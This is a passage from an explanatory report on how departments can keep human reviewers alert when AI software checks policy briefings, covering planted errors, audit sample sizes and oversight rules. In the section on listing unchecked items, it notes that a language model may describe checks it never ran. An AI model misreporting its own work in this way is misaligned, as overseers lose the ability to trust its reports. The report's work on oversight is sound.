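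The Los Angeles court assistant that Worledge and colleagues tested also quoted passages, and the law students who used it became more accurate. But it gave a verdict on each requirement too, so the result doesn't show whether removing the verdict would help. A department should probably show reviewers the full passage and reasoning. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw the AI's complete solution than when they saw part of it.

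Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the effect of asking people questions while they review written work. The 214 online participants judged AI-written plans and drafts for five tasks, such as tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five tasks contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, a second had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed, and a third answered both questions. A fourth group only clicked "Proceed".

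Results were better with the question about assumptions than with the what-if question, but not significantly different from those with no question. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question even appeared to make accurate feedback less likely than no question did. The abstract nevertheless describes the assumptions question as the most effective at reducing over-reliance.

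That last result is hard to trust. The model reverses both the raw ranking of all four groups and the finding that people judged faultless drafts more accurately than faulty ones. Accidentally swapping the labels for accurate and inaccurate answers would produce both reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues don't explain them. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to believe that a question is better than none. Participants considered the what-if question more helpful although it worked less well, which suggests that departments shouldn't choose questions by popularity.

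Removing the score means managers can no longer sort papers by it. Even without a score, people will read an empty list of flags as a pass.

### A list of what the software did not check

An empty list is less reassuring if it comes with a statement of what the software left out. For the insulation briefing, the statement might say:

- The software compared 13 of the 41 cited claims with their sources.
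- It could not open the spreadsheet behind the cost table.
- It did not have the minister's request or her earlier decisions.
- It did not assess whether 70% of landlords are likely to apply.

The first line would keep a reader from assuming that the software checked every citation. The program should compile the first two lines from its records of which files it opened and which claims it compared, because a language model asked to describe what it checked might give a plausible account of checks it did not run.

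The closest evidence comes from a medical setting. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told participants either how accurate the AI's recommendations were or how likely they were to be wrong. Emphasising the risk of error did more to limit the AI's influence. A reviewer may therefore be more careful if told that a check "misses about three in ten planted errors" than if told that it "finds about seven in ten".

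A list of unchecked items shows the reviewer where to look more precisely than a general warning does, and it takes little work to produce. But if the same four lines appear on every briefing, people will soon stop reading them, as they do with terms and conditions. A department could use training to explain the limits that apply to every briefing, and print on each briefing only the limits specific to it.

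### Giving the reviewer what the software does badly

A reviewer who is told what the software missed may still not look for it, so a department can also change her task. It could replace the question of whether the briefing is good with three others on the review form: which options are missing, which assumption would change the recommendation if it were wrong, and what a landlord would say about the briefing.

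She could answer part of this before opening the briefing, by reading only a short statement of the problem and writing down the responses she would expect to see. When she compares her list with the briefing's, she can notice a missing regulation that nothing in the text would bring to mind. This takes perhaps ten minutes, plus any time the writer then spends analysing a new option.

Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions seems to be the closest anyone has come to testing this arrangement, and their result is unclear. The argument for the arrangement is mainly that automated checkers are good with numbers and poor at judging assumptions.

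Reviewers may leave the part assigned to the software unchecked. Even software that catches 90% of false figures misses one in ten, and a wrong total can matter as much as a missing option. The reviewer should therefore still check the few figures on which the recommendation depends. The department should also revisit the division of work whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because the software may then miss different errors.

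### Planting errors to monitor reviewers

Any of these arrangements could fail without anyone noticing. A department can check for this by occasionally putting a known error into a draft and recording whether the reviewer finds it. Airports do this with baggage screening, where software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and afterwards tells the screener that the weapons weren't real.

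For a department with a checker, the most useful errors to plant are those the checker misses. A colleague puts an error in the insulation briefing, runs the checker and keeps the error only if the checker doesn't flag it. If reviewers find half of such errors in January and a quarter in June, they may have started to rely on the checker. The comparison means little unless the errors planted in the two months are about equally hard to find.

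Planting errors might also improve review directly, because reviewers are less likely to miss errors when they see them more often. But a department that planted only false figures would train its reviewers to look for those rather than for other kinds of error.

One planted error a month gives only 12 results a year for each reviewer. If a reviewer finds nine, her true hit rate could plausibly be from about 43% to 95%, so a department should combine results for the whole team and not use them to rank individuals. It should also tell reviewers that the programme exists, or they will feel tricked when they find out.

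Somebody must record every planted error and remove it before sign-out, because one left in by accident could reach the minister. Planting errors in copies of old papers is safer, but reviewers who recognise a test may take more care than usual. The experiments on code and translation used planted errors in short studies, which shows that the measurement is possible, but not whether planting errors keeps reviewers alert over months of ordinary work.

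### Auditing documents that passed

Planted errors measure how well people find known faults. To learn how many real errors escape, a department has to re-examine finished documents. It takes a random sample of those that passed both the checker and the reviewer, and asks a knowledgeable auditor to check them against their sources. The auditor should not know which documents went through the checker, so the sample should also include some that did not. Such audits can find problems that nobody has reported, as the audit of Los Angeles debt judgments did.

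#### How many clean audits are enough

Suppose the auditor finds no serious error in *n* documents. The true error rate may still be above zero, because she may have picked good documents by luck. If a share *p* of all documents contain a serious error, the chance that *n* random documents are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

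The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is good for samples of 30 or more.

| Documents audited, all clean | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Showing that fewer than 1% of documents contain a serious error therefore takes about 300 clean audits. A single error among the 300 raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 1.6%, and the department would then need roughly 470 audits in total, with no further errors. Even a good process will often fail this test. If the true rate is 0.5%, the chance that 300 audited documents are all clean is only 22%.

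The rule also assumes that the auditor finds every serious error. If she finds only half, 300 clean audits show that the rate is below about 2%, and she needs 600 to lower the limit to 1%. A department can estimate the share of errors she finds by adding some documents with planted errors to the sample.

#### What a small team can do instead

A team that writes 30 papers a year can't complete 300 audits soon enough to be useful, but it can still find out whether it has a serious problem. If a quarter of its papers contain a serious error, a careful audit of ten has a 94% chance of finding at least one such paper. If only 5% do, the chance is 40%. Ten clean audits are therefore good evidence against a very high error rate, but weak evidence against a low one.

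If reviewers save their comments before opening the flags, the team has two separate lists of errors for each paper and can use the overlap to estimate how many errors both missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose the reviewer found six real errors in a briefing and the checker found five, with three errors on both lists. The checker found half of the reviewer's errors, so it probably found about half of all the errors, which suggests there were about ten. Together they found eight, leaving about two.

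This calculation assumes that an error the reviewer missed was no harder for the checker to find than one she caught. In practice some errors are hard for both to find, so the estimate will usually be too low. It is also unreliable for a single paper with few errors, so the team should add up the numbers over ten or twenty papers. If the two lists mostly contain the same errors, the checker is adding little.

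It also takes little effort to keep a record of errors found after sign-out, including who found each one and whether the checker had flagged it. The team can't calculate an error rate from this record, since many errors are never found. But if three similar errors appeared in a year, the team would know what to add to the reviewer's form.

### What official guidance asks of reviewers

Official guidance includes human oversight of AI but mostly leaves the method to the people doing it. In March 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what the British government had told civil servants about using generative AI to draft policy advice, and how it ensured accuracy. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that the relevant principles and guidance are in its AI Knowledge Hub. More than 221,000 civil servants had taken part in a training initiative since October. On accuracy, she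 said that departments take part in large pilots to gather evidence of how AI performs. She did not mention a procedure for reviewing drafts.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and decide not to follow it. The article also says that these people should be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest requirement, because a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still skip the unflagged pages late in the day.

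A tool that checks policy documents would normally fall outside the article. The Act treats AI as high-risk mainly when it is a safety component of certain products or has a listed use, such as assessing claims for public benefits, selecting job applicants or examining asylum applications. The list does not include commenting on a briefing about home insulation. Even within the listed areas, the Act exempts some systems that only improve the result of work a person has already completed, unless they profile individuals. Software that checked officials' decisions on individual benefit claims would need a legal assessment, because it could influence what happens to a claimant.

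A department can still adopt the requirements, but it would do better to restate them as something it can observe, such as whether the reviewer saved her own comments before opening the automated check's flags.

### Whether the extra steps use up the time saved

One objection is that supervising a checker can use up the time a department bought it to save. Suppose the checker saves a reviewer 30 minutes on each of 200 briefings a year, or 100 hours in total. Reading every draft in full before opening the flags adds back 25 minutes per briefing, or about 83 hours. Planting errors takes another 15 hours, and auditing ten papers takes 30. Together these steps take about 128 hours, 28 more than the checker saves.

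Some of the 100 hours may not be a real saving. If the reviewer saved them by skipping passages she should have read, errors will get through, and the break-even calculation would count them against the tool. But a manager with a backlog will reasonably reply that the hours saved are visible to her while the missed errors aren't.

A better approach is to reserve the slow steps for papers where an error would do the most harm. If reviewers read only the 20 briefings that go to Cabinet in full before seeing the flags, that step takes about 8 hours instead of 83. Planted errors and audits bring the total to 53 hours, which leaves 47 hours of the original saving. The quick steps, such as removing the score and listing what the software did not check, can apply to every paper.

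This relies on someone correctly deciding which papers are important before anyone knows which contain errors. A routine briefing can become important a month later, when another team copies its cost estimate into a Cabinet paper. The department could therefore also give the full reading to a few routine papers chosen at random. Adding ten would take about four more hours a year.
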